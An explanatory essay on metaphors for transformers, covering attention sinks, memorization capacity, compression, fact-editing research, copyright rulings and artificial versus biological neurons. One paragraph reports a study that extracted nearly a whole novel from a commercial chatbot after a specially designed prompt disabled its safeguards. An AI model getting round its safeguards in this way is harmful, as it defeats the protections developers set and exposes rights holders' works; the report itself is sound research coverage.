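The market reading is most useful for the case in which nothing matches. Customers who dislike everything on the shelf can leave without buying, and choice models often represent this as an outside option with a score of 0. Attention can have one too. Give it a value of 0, and the only change to the formula is an extra 1 in the denominator, because e to the power of 0 is 1:

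> weight of token i = e^(score i) / (1 + sum of e^(score j) over all tokens)

With three scores of −5, the outside option gets 98% of the weight and the output drops from 30 to about 0.6, so the head can now return something close to a miss. In the original example, where there was something relevant to find, the output changes only from 16.95 to 15.55.

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the extra term to a 2023 proposal by Miller and notes that OpenAI trained its GPT-OSS models with a version of it, reportedly because it makes training more stable. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, proved that standard softmax is generally not the best choice in a simplified model of attention. In that model, heads that have found nothing useful still add noise to the result, and the extra term lets a head switch off.

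### Attention sinks

Training seems to produce an outside option even when engineers don't build one in. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a pattern in which heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports such sinks in models of many sizes, including small ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues studied a model with 15 billion parameters and found that the first token received 46.7% of the weight on average, and 83% in one layer.

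The first token is often a marker for the start of the text. Its value tends to be close to zero, so weight on it adds almost nothing to the output, and it can serve as an outside option. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this to rewrite the output as an average over the other tokens, multiplied by the share of weight that doesn't go to the first token, or sink. If a sink with score 0 and value 0 is placed before the three tokens with scores of −5, the arithmetic is the same as before. The average over the three tokens is 30, the sink takes 98% of the weight, and the head returns about 0.6.

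*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives the strongest reason to think that sinks exist to let a head contribute nothing. The paper defines a task in which a head should contribute something when a trigger token appears and nothing otherwise, as some heads in real models do. It proves that a single softmax layer can get its error close to zero only by putting almost all its weight on a fixed sink token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, it proves only that at least one layer must do this at some position without a trigger. Attention does not need a sink if it replaces softmax with a function that can give every token a weight of zero.

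Experiments mostly support this. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the extra 1 in the denominator cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters when each weight depended only on its own score. But *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that models with 160 million parameters still relied on the initial tokens to some extent when given the extra term. Evidently, models with an outside option don't always learn to make full use of it.

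The sinks also show how a financial metaphor can mislead specialists. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes softmax as forcing every head to "spend a budget", and concludes that almost half of the model's reading capacity went on a marker. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls the first token a "meaningless dumping ground" and the weight on it "capacity spent on noise". But a head computes its full set of scores whatever the result, and if it has nothing to contribute, a large weight on an empty token is the correct outcome. The budget metaphor makes that weight look wasteful because money spent on one thing is no longer available for another.

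However, there is some evidence that the sinks hurt performance. *What Broke & Why* describes a modification that multiplies each head's output by a learned gate, which can be close to zero. Training with the gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, improved perplexity by more than 0.2 and raised scores on a broad knowledge test by about two points. But the gate also lets the network scale each number in a head's output separately, which a sink can't do, and that could explain the improvement just as well.

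Older translation systems sometimes had to match a word with an empty placeholder, NULL, when it had no counterpart in the other language. Bahdanau and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and listed avoiding it as an advantage of their system, whose weighted averages handled phrases of different lengths without a placeholder. Transformers still ended up with a placeholder of their own, though it deals with a different problem, that of a head with nothing to do.

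### Prices, scarcity and self-interest

Apart from market shares and the outside option, little of the market metaphor applies to attention. Attention has no prices because it has no scarcity. The weights for one query sum to one, but nothing limits the total weight that a key receives from different queries, and supplying a value doesn't use it up. So if a hundred later tokens all put most of their weight on the token "keys", it doesn't become more expensive, and each of them receives as much as it would have alone.

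Attention also lacks the self-interest found in a market. Unlike traders, who gain or lose by a deal, tokens and heads have no payoffs of their own. Training adjusts all the parameters together to improve a single measure of the model's predictions, so there is no reason to expect tokens to bargain, hoard or misrepresent what they offer.

Some AI systems do contain real markets, in which "price", "property" and "competition" describe what the software does. These systems look quite different from attention. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace them to John Holland's work in 1985 and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of 1999. In the basic design, many small programs bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the previous owner of that right, takes an action, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's payment. No program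 can bid more than its wealth, so programs that make useful moves grow richer and act more often.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market can perform the same calculation as a simple neural network without attention. In their construction, each possible layer is a program, but the programs don't really compete, because only those matching the network's actual layers have any wealth. The market would learn by transferring wealth, unlike the network, and they acknowledge that searching through large numbers of programs is less efficient than ordinary training.

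They do identify something like a price in ordinary training. Training works backward through the network from the output, calculating how much a small change in each activation would improve the final result. A firm that knows what its products will sell for can value its raw materials in the same way. This parallel applies to how a network learns and doesn't support the idea that tokens trade while the model processes a text.

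Technical writing often uses softer versions of the market idea. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) considers a different function for the weights because in some tasks it makes sense for them "to not compete with each other". Here "compete" means only that one softmax weight cannot rise unless others fall. Heads in a standard transformer don't compete even in this sense, since each has its own softmax and the layer adds their outputs. Sagitova and colleagues studied an alternative in which heads do compete in this sense, because they all share one total. In their model of how heads specialize during training, the heads first learn the same thing and later diverge because of small initial differences, not rivalry.

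Arora goes further in *Some intuitions about transformers* when explaining induction heads, which need an earlier head to leave information for a later one. The earlier head creates a landmark that announces what it is and adds "look at me". A specialist can easily translate this into matrices, but someone who reads only the explanation may picture a model full of little agents with wishes. Market metaphors carry the greatest risk of this, because seeking, offering and competing all require somebody with an interest in the outcome. They could also lead readers to overestimate what models can do, since people often credit markets with knowing more than any of their members.

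### From one paragraph in 2014 to the name of the operation

The term "attention" began as an aside in a paper by Bahdanau and colleagues, who mostly wrote about "alignment" and "soft-search" and called their system RNNsearch. Arora points out that they mentioned attention in only one paragraph, where they wrote that their method "intuitively" implements a mechanism of attention. Three years later, the word was in the title of the transformer paper.

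The attention metaphor suited the original system well. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length and translated from that, which worked badly for long sentences. RNNsearch kept a vector for every word in the source sentence and computed new weights over the English words each time it produced a French one. For "European Economic Area", the weights jumped ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then moved back one word at a time, as a human translator's eyes might. Trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the system scored 26.8 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 17.8 for the older design, and it did not get worse as sentences grew longer.

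The comparison with a translator's moving gaze fails for a transformer because every token has its own query and the network handles all the tokens of a text in parallel. Lee and Trott calculate that GPT-3 performs 9,216 attention operations for every new word. The model isn't "looking" at any single place, so a person who pictures one spotlight moving across the page will underestimate how much information the network can combine at once.

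Shalizi has two objections to the name "attention", and both are right about the bare formula but less so about a trained model. The first is that human attention is selective, while softmax gives some weight to every available vector. But a head with widely spaced scores can give one token nearly all the weight, and people also register some of what they ignore, such as their own name in a conversation across the room. The second is that what people attend to depends on their current state, while a head only measures similarity. But a head computes its query from the token's current vector, which reflects the layers before it, so the same word can draw on different tokens in different contexts.

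People can't process everything, so they use attention to limit what they process. A deeper difference is that attention in a transformer adds computation. Each token needs a score for every earlier token, so this computation grows with the square of the text's length. In Kayyam and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model, attention accounted for 29% of the computation with 128 tokens and 54% with 4,096.

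People also normally perceive something in more detail when they attend to it. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the averaging in a transformer's attention leads to "reduced effective resolution", and they introduced multiple heads partly to make up for this. A single head that divides its weight between two words returns a mixture in which the two may be hard to tell apart. With two heads, the network can take information from each word separately.

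The name also implies that a token with a large weight is interesting or important. Arora mentions a head in GPT-2 small that moves information from each token to the next one, which depends on position and has little to do with what the words mean. Sinks are a more serious counterexample. If large weights showed interest, the 15-billion-parameter model would be interested mostly in the start-of-text marker. *Queries, Keys, and Values* says that the weights show where a layer looks but not what it transmits, and that finding out what a head contributes requires experiments that change its activity. Researchers have disagreed for years about how far attention weights can explain a model's output.

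In experiments on GPT-2 that Lee and Trott describe, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". Three heads copy that name to the final position, partly because four other heads block them from copying "John". Those four depend on two more that mark the second "John" as a repetition. The natural description, that the model attends to Mary, leaves out most of this process, in which the repeated name matters as much as the one the model produces.

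Of the three comparisons, attending suggests agency most strongly, because in ordinary life attention belongs to someone who is aware of something and can usually choose to turn to something else. Bahdanau and colleagues already wrote that the decoder, the part of their network that produces the translation, "decides" which words to pay attention to. Nothing in the attention formula corresponds to awareness or choice, though we can't tell from that alone what a large system built from it might do.

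Arora prefers to think of attention as information flow. This avoids implying an observer, and it makes cooperation between layers easier to understand, since one head can move information that a later head uses. But the metaphor can mislead, because information doesn't leave its source as water leaves a tank. The vector for "keys" doesn't change when "cabinet" receives information from it.

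## Does a language model look its answers up in stored text?

An attention head draws only on the text the model is processing. People also apply the lookup metaphor to the whole model, as if training had filled a database and each question retrieved an entry. Polls suggest that many people think ChatGPT works roughly this way, and courts in Germany, England and the United States have had to consider how far this is true.

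Some AI products do look things up. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three kinds of memory that people often confuse. Parametric memory is whatever training left in the parameters. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently processing. External memory is everything outside the model, such as web pages, documents and records of earlier chats. When a chatbot searches the web, other software fetches a page and adds it to the model's input, so "lookup" is literally accurate. The dispute is about parametric memory, which is all a model has from its training when search is off.

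### A table with too many rows

The most literal version of the metaphor is a table with one row for every possible context, where each row lists the probabilities of the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 contexts of one token and 2.5 billion of two. For ten tokens, the number is:

> 50,000¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶

That is about 10⁴⁷ rows. With eleven tokens, there would be more rows than atoms in the Earth, and current models accept contexts of many thousands of tokens.

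Nearly all of these contexts are gibberish, but even without them the table would have far more rows than the training text could fill. Suppose that only ten tokens could plausibly come next at each step. There would then be 10 billion plausible contexts of ten tokens, which a computer could easily store, but 10²⁰ of twenty tokens. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion different contexts of that length, so at least 99.9999% of the rows would be empty. The table would have nothing to return for most sentences that people might write.

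Shalizi notes that a language model which estimates its probabilities directly from counts, as older models did, keeps running into contexts that never appeared in its training text. A transformer must instead apply what it learned from similar contexts, without searching its training text, which it can no longer access.

The counting argument rules out a complete table, but not a model that stores many passages and uses some other method for the rest, or one that stores all its training text in compressed form. Whether either is possible depends on how much the parameters can hold.

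### How much the parameters can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization by training small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so specifying a sequence takes 704. No part of a random sequence gives any clue to the rest, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorized something about it.

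As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25.1 million bits, enough to store about 35,700 of the sequences. That is 3.65 bits per parameter, close to the estimate of about 3.6 for the whole family of models. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits memorized per parameter, so the models didn't use most of the extra precision for memorization.

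Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is one bit for every 520 training tokens. They put the training text at about 7 terabytes, which seems low for plain text because it allows less than half a byte per token. Even 7 terabytes is about 1,900 times the model's capacity.

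Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented facts and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and arrived at about 0.78. For the same 8-billion-parameter model, the three estimates imply:

| What the models memorized | Bits per parameter | Capacity | Training text compared with capacity |
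|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 1,900 times larger |
| Invented facts | 2 | 2 GB | 3,500 times larger |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.78 GB | 9,000 times larger |

The estimates depend on the material and the training. Morris and colleagues tested capacity on models of at most about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion is a big extrapolation. But the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact figure, because the model's file is only about 32 gigabytes, too small to hold 7 terabytes of already compact text.

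The model still has enough capacity to store many individual works. A novel is roughly half a megabyte of plain text, so 3.6 gigabytes could hold about 7,000 uncompressed novels if the model stored nothing else.

A model can also have room for facts without storing their wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store. However, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The number of parameters needed depends heavily on what counts as a fact and how often it appears in training.

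Morris and colleagues then repeated their experiment with real text from the web. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about particular passages and got better at predicting unseen text. Models trained on the largest datasets, from which duplicates had been removed, completed passages from the training text hardly more often than passages from outside it, so a correct completion was evidence that the model had learned English rather than stored the passage.

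### Compression as a metaphor and as mathematics

A model too small to hold its training text might keep a degraded version of it. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web in a 2023 *New Yorker* article. JPEG is a format that shrinks photographs by discarding fine detail.

The metaphor reflects a formal equivalence between prediction and compression. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, and better predictions make the compressed text shorter. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code needs log₂(1/p) bits to record that token. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

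But restoring a text exactly takes both the model and the code. For most texts the code is long, so the model is more like the program that unpacks an archive than the archive. The code is very short only when the model has memorized the text. If the model gives each correct token of a 100-token lyric a probability of 99%, the code is about 1.5 bits long, and the model has a 37% chance of writing the lyric out perfectly when it samples from those probabilities. If each correct token gets 10%, the code is about 332 bits long and the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

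Morris and colleagues define memorization by how much further a text can be compressed when the model is available. They then subtract whatever a model with only general knowledge could have predicted. Otherwise, a model that had learned arithmetic would seem to have memorized every sum it got right.

Training discards most of the detail in the text, as the JPEG comparison implies, but it does so unevenly. A JPEG loses some detail all over the picture, whereas a language model can keep one song almost word for word and nothing specific about another text of the same length. The model's errors also don't resemble the blur in a badly compressed photograph, since a model that lacks a fact may well produce a precise and fluent falsehood. Shalizi points out that a language model works the same way when it "hallucinates" as when it gets things right.

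Shalizi prefers the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of a language model to a library catalogue. On this view, prompting the model is something like searching for similar passages and then sampling what comes after them. Shalizi stresses "something like" because the model generates new text and doesn't reproduce its sources.

Shalizi also proposes an experiment that would show how much of a model's ability comes from compression alone. Lempel-Ziv, the method behind common file-compression programs, builds a dictionary of repeated sequences. Someone could give it as much memory as a language model has, run it on the same training text, and use it to generate a chatbot's replies. Shalizi expects it to predict text about as well as the neural network, at least with enough data, and wants to know how it would compare in other respects. The closest study Shalizi had found, by Delétang and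 colleagues in 2023, used an ordinary compression program with far less memory.

Picturing a model as a store of answers can lead people to both underrate and overrate it. They may expect it to fail at any question nobody has answered before. Lin's counterexample is AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose solutions and an automatic checker to select them. It improved on the best known solutions to several of 67 mathematical problems. People may also trust a model's routine answers too much, because entries in a database have usually been added deliberately.

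### Books that come out nearly whole

Researchers have extracted far more text from models than the averages suggest. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. For that probability to reach 50%, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 50% chance covered 42% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

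Commercial chatbots have filters and training meant to stop them from reproducing memorized text, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got around these in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after disabling its safeguards with a specially designed prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without such a prompt, while GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. The results for these 2025 models depend partly on how readily each one refuses, so a low figure doesn't show that a model hasn't memorized the book.

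This is strong evidence that models store some works, since nobody could guess a novel from a general knowledge of English. The most likely reason for the unevenness is repetition. Harry Potter is copied and quoted all over the web, so the training text probably contained many passages hundreds of times. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, so their results don't conflict with these. A model's memory of its training text is therefore very uneven, and an average number of bits per token is a poor guide to how much of any particular book the model has stored.

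### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Some researchers have looked for the store itself, mainly in the feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that these layers can be written in almost the same form as attention:

> feed-forward output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the token's vector, f is the non-linear function, and each k and v is a row or column of one of the layer's two matrices. The layer compares x with every key, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches x. Unlike the keys and values in attention, these are parameters, so they can carry information from training. The weights on the values also don't have to sum to one. If f turns negative numbers into zero, the lookup returns nothing for a token that matches no key.

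Geva and colleagues examined 160 keys in a 16-layer model and found recognizable patterns in the texts that activated each key most. In lower layers, the texts often ended with the same word, while in upper layers they were more likely to share a topic, such as television. But a typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value. The layer was therefore combining many partial matches, and a person who imagined it retrieving one record would usually predict the wrong token.

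More recently, engineers have added real lookup tables. Shalizi mentions that Khandelwal and colleagues improved a language model in 2020 by letting it search for similar contexts in stored text. DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, which is part of the network. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to pick rows from a large table of learned vectors and adds the result to the residual stream. A gate reduces the contribution when it doesn't suit the context. A vocabulary of 50,000 gives 125 trillion combinations of three tokens, too many for each to have its own row, so a fixed formula assigns many combinations to the same row.

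In DeepSeek's tests, a model with 27 billion parameters and Engram beat a model of the same size without it by 3.4 points on a test of general knowledge and 5 points on a test of reasoning. DeepSeek suggests that the table saves the early layers from reconstructing fixed phrases, such as the names of famous people. The model did best when the table got about a fifth to a quarter of the parameters that the network uses selectively, and did worse when the table got more. The improvement from adding a table suggests that ordinary transformers are not already efficient lookup tables, and the decline with a larger one suggests that they need more than lookup.

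### Can researchers find and change a single fact?

If a model stored facts as a database does, each fact would have a location. Deleting the entry there would remove the fact. Changing the fact would require editing that same location, and every answer that depended on it would then change too. Researchers have tested all of these predictions.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. For each fact, they identified a handful of neurons in BERT's feed-forward layers that contributed most to the correct answer. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. The neurons evidently help the model recall a fact, but they differ from a database entry, which could no longer be looked up once deleted.

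In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" until the model no longer answered correctly, then restored the original activations at one place in the network at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Restoring those of the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name had a large effect. Meng and colleagues then changed one matrix in that region so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences worded differently from the one used for the edit.

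In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether edits work best in the layers that the restoration test identifies. Across many facts in a larger model, GPT-J, they found almost no relation between a layer's test result and how well edits to it worked. Edits could work just as well in layers where the test had found little trace of the fact. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but it doesn't show that the edit found a stored entry there and rewrote it.

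In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether methods that edit a model's neurons are editing facts. A person who learns that Canada's capital has moved to Rome can also say which country Rome is now the capital of, but edited models often failed such reversed questions. They also failed when a prompt used a synonym. The same methods could locate and change grammatical patterns, such as using "this" with singular nouns and "these" with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons store patterns in how tokens appear together, and that "knowledge" is too strong a word for these patterns.

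Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments give another reason to doubt that feed-forward layers are a dedicated fact store. Models trained without those layers still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, provided each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. Large models that have feed-forward layers may still store most of their facts there, but transformers can evidently store facts elsewhere.

Researchers have since developed more editing methods, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual tests overstated how well they worked. Those tests gave the model the correct earlier words of an answer while it was producing the later ones. When models had to write the whole answer unaided, the average success rate fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. Researchers can change particular answers, and some parts of a network matter more than others for a given fact. But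 nobody has found a separate record for each fact that could be deleted or corrected without affecting anything else.

### What courts have said a model contains

The choice of metaphor matters in copyright law because, in some countries, a copy inside a model can infringe even if no user sees it.

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, without web search. The models produced altered but clearly recognizable versions.

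OpenAI argued that the parameters reflect what the model learned from its entire training data, and that GEMA had not identified any distinct record of the lyrics. The court held that GEMA didn't need to. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording and still counts as a copy, and to a type of JPEG that scatters its information throughout the file. In the court's view, it didn't matter whether the process was called storing or learning, as long as the lyrics could be reproduced from the model.

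OpenAI also tried to show that users can provoke such outputs. It gave the chatbot a riddle of thirteen questions whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this helped GEMA, because GEMA's prompts were much simpler. The mathematics of compression supports the court, because OpenAI's riddle contained most of the information needed to produce the lines. A song's title contains very little of the information in its lyrics, so the rest must have come from the model.

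The court's comparisons work well for these nine lyrics and are consistent with the failure to find separate records for individual facts. They would not justify calling a model a copy of all its training data, because a model can't reproduce most of that data, whereas an MP3 reproduces its recording every time. The court did not make that claim, and it distinguished memorization from merely extracting information.

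Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to an incidental effect of training. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* accepts that models can memorize but objects to the word "storage", and argues that the real issue is whether they can reproduce a work. OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court. In July 2026, the regional court ruled against the music generator Suno in LG München I (2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again relied on the comparison with JPEG and MP3 files.

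A week before the OpenAI ruling, an English judge reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) concerned Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise step by step and is not a language model. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because Stability would have broken the law if it had made the model's parameters in the United Kingdom.

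The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy. She discussed an earlier case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy even though it held the copied data for only a fraction of a second. But she found that Stable Diffusion's parameters store no copyright works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

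This is weaker evidence against storage than it sounds, because Getty had not claimed that the model contained copies of its pictures, so the judge did not have to weigh extraction evidence like GEMA's. She also found that early versions often reproduced watermarks because of memorization, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*. Evidently, the "patterns" a model learns can include a particular company's mark. The word "learnt" can lead readers to overlook such cases, just as "stored" can lead them to overlook how much a model generalizes. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

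In the United States, the main question in 2025 was whether training was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup assumed that the models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, and still ruled that training on them was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing text. Alsup compared their complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since this too could produce competing books. His fair use ruling did not cover Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle those claims.

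Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren in Kadrey v. Meta, because a child who learns to write can't produce countless competing works in almost no time. He still ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. Meta's models had produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books, which fits the tiny share of *Sandman Slim* that Cooper and colleagues could extract. Both judges' comparisons were about how training affects the market for books, and neither depended on how the parameters represent text.

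In February 2025, a judge found that Ross Intelligence, an AI company, had infringed copyright by using material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges explicitly said the case was not about generative AI.

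The European Union's highest court may soon decide part of the question for Germany. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 one of the court's advisers suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. A court can judge such answers by comparing them with the original articles, without deciding whether the model stored the text or learned it.

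## Are the units of a transformer like neurons?

Researchers looking for single facts in BERT called the units they found "knowledge neurons", and an English judge wrote of what a model had "learnt". Both words compare a network to a brain, which suggests that each unit stands for something and that a large collection of units might learn, suffer damage or even feel as a brain does. Knowing what a unit computes and how it got its name helps to show which of these ideas are right.

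### From true-or-false neurons to feed-forward units

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a statement that is either true or false. Their neuron fires when enough excitatory inputs arrive together, unless an inhibitory input blocks it. They proved that networks of these neurons can compute any logical combination of their inputs, except those that require a neuron to fire when no input is active. As an example, they designed a small network that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only briefly.

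McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons change as an animal learns, while the ones in their model stayed fixed. They showed that a larger fixed network could behave like one that changes, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". In the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a version with connections that could change during training. The nodes in today's networks are still based on what neuroscientists knew at that time, according to Quanta Magazine (2021).

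In a transformer, these units make up the feed-forward layers. Each such layer in the original design of Vaswani and colleagues has 2,048 units, and each unit takes in all 512 numbers of a token's vector:

> activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂ + b)

The x's are the token's numbers, and the w's and b are parameters. Suppose a unit has only three inputs, 2, 1 and 3, with weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and b is −1. The sum is 2, so the activation is 2. If the last input drops to 0, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. A negative weight acts as inhibition, but other inputs can outweigh it, and the output can be any positive number instead of just on or off.

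Attention contains no units of this kind, because an attention head multiplies activations by other activations, whereas a unit multiplies them only by fixed weights. So even by the 1943 definition, "neural network" describes only part of a transformer.

### What a living neuron does differently

Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, review how pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, differ from artificial units:

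| | Feed-forward unit | Pyramidal neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One number | A series of electrical spikes |
| Timing | Plays no part | Milliseconds can matter |
| Combining inputs | One weighted sum | Branches that transform their own inputs first |
| Chemistry | None | Transmitters, receptors and ion channels |
| Learning | Training traces errors back through the whole network | Connections change, probably using signals available nearby |

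A neuron's branches, called dendrites, can produce spikes of their own. One type of these spikes occurs only when the neurotransmitter glutamate arrives at a place where the voltage is already high enough, so it detects inputs that coincide. This type of spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only a short way along the branch.

Hu and colleagues also describe human dendrites in which a single branch can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. No feed-forward unit can do this. If the unit is silent without input, its bias b can't be positive. If each input alone turns it on, each weight must be large enough to outweigh b. The two weights together then outweigh b by even more, so the unit also responds to both inputs together. An artificial network needs at least one extra layer to do what the branch does.

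To compare a biological neuron with artificial units, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed five to eight layers, according to their university's brain research centre, ELSC (2021). When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. Human neurons seem even harder to imitate. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of the same size imitated simulated human cells less accurately than simulated rat cells.

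It therefore makes little sense to compare a model with a brain by counting units and neurons. But the experiment doesn't show that one neuron is as capable as a five-layer network, because a process can be hard to imitate without being useful. It also doesn't show that simple units limit what a network can do. McCulloch and Pitts built logic from even simpler units, and the network that imitated the neuron was made of ordinary artificial ones.

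### One unit, one concept?

Researchers have a better reason to study single units than the name "neuron". Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would not change what the model does. No single number in the stream therefore has special status. A feed-forward layer, however, applies the function max(0, …) to each unit separately, so a rotation there would change the result. This makes feed-forward units a sensible place to look for individual numbers with a meaning, if training gives any of them one.

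One early success came from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a model trained only to predict text one byte at a time. A single unit in the model came to track whether a review was positive or negative, and it directly influenced the text the model generated. This is good evidence about one unit and one property, but it reveals little about the thousands of other units in a network.

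Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can easily miss this with the usual method, which is to run many sentences through the model and look for what those that most activate a unit have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) applied this method to several datasets. A unit often seemed to encode a single simple concept on one dataset but a different concept on another. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

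The likely reason is that a unit responding to both song titles and chemical names will look like a song unit in a collection of music reviews. The same problem could affect the patterns that Geva and colleagues found in feed-forward keys, since they too relied on the texts that activated each key most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends using several datasets, which helps, but no collection of datasets contains everything a unit might respond to.

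### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for why training produces units with several meanings is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of its own unit.

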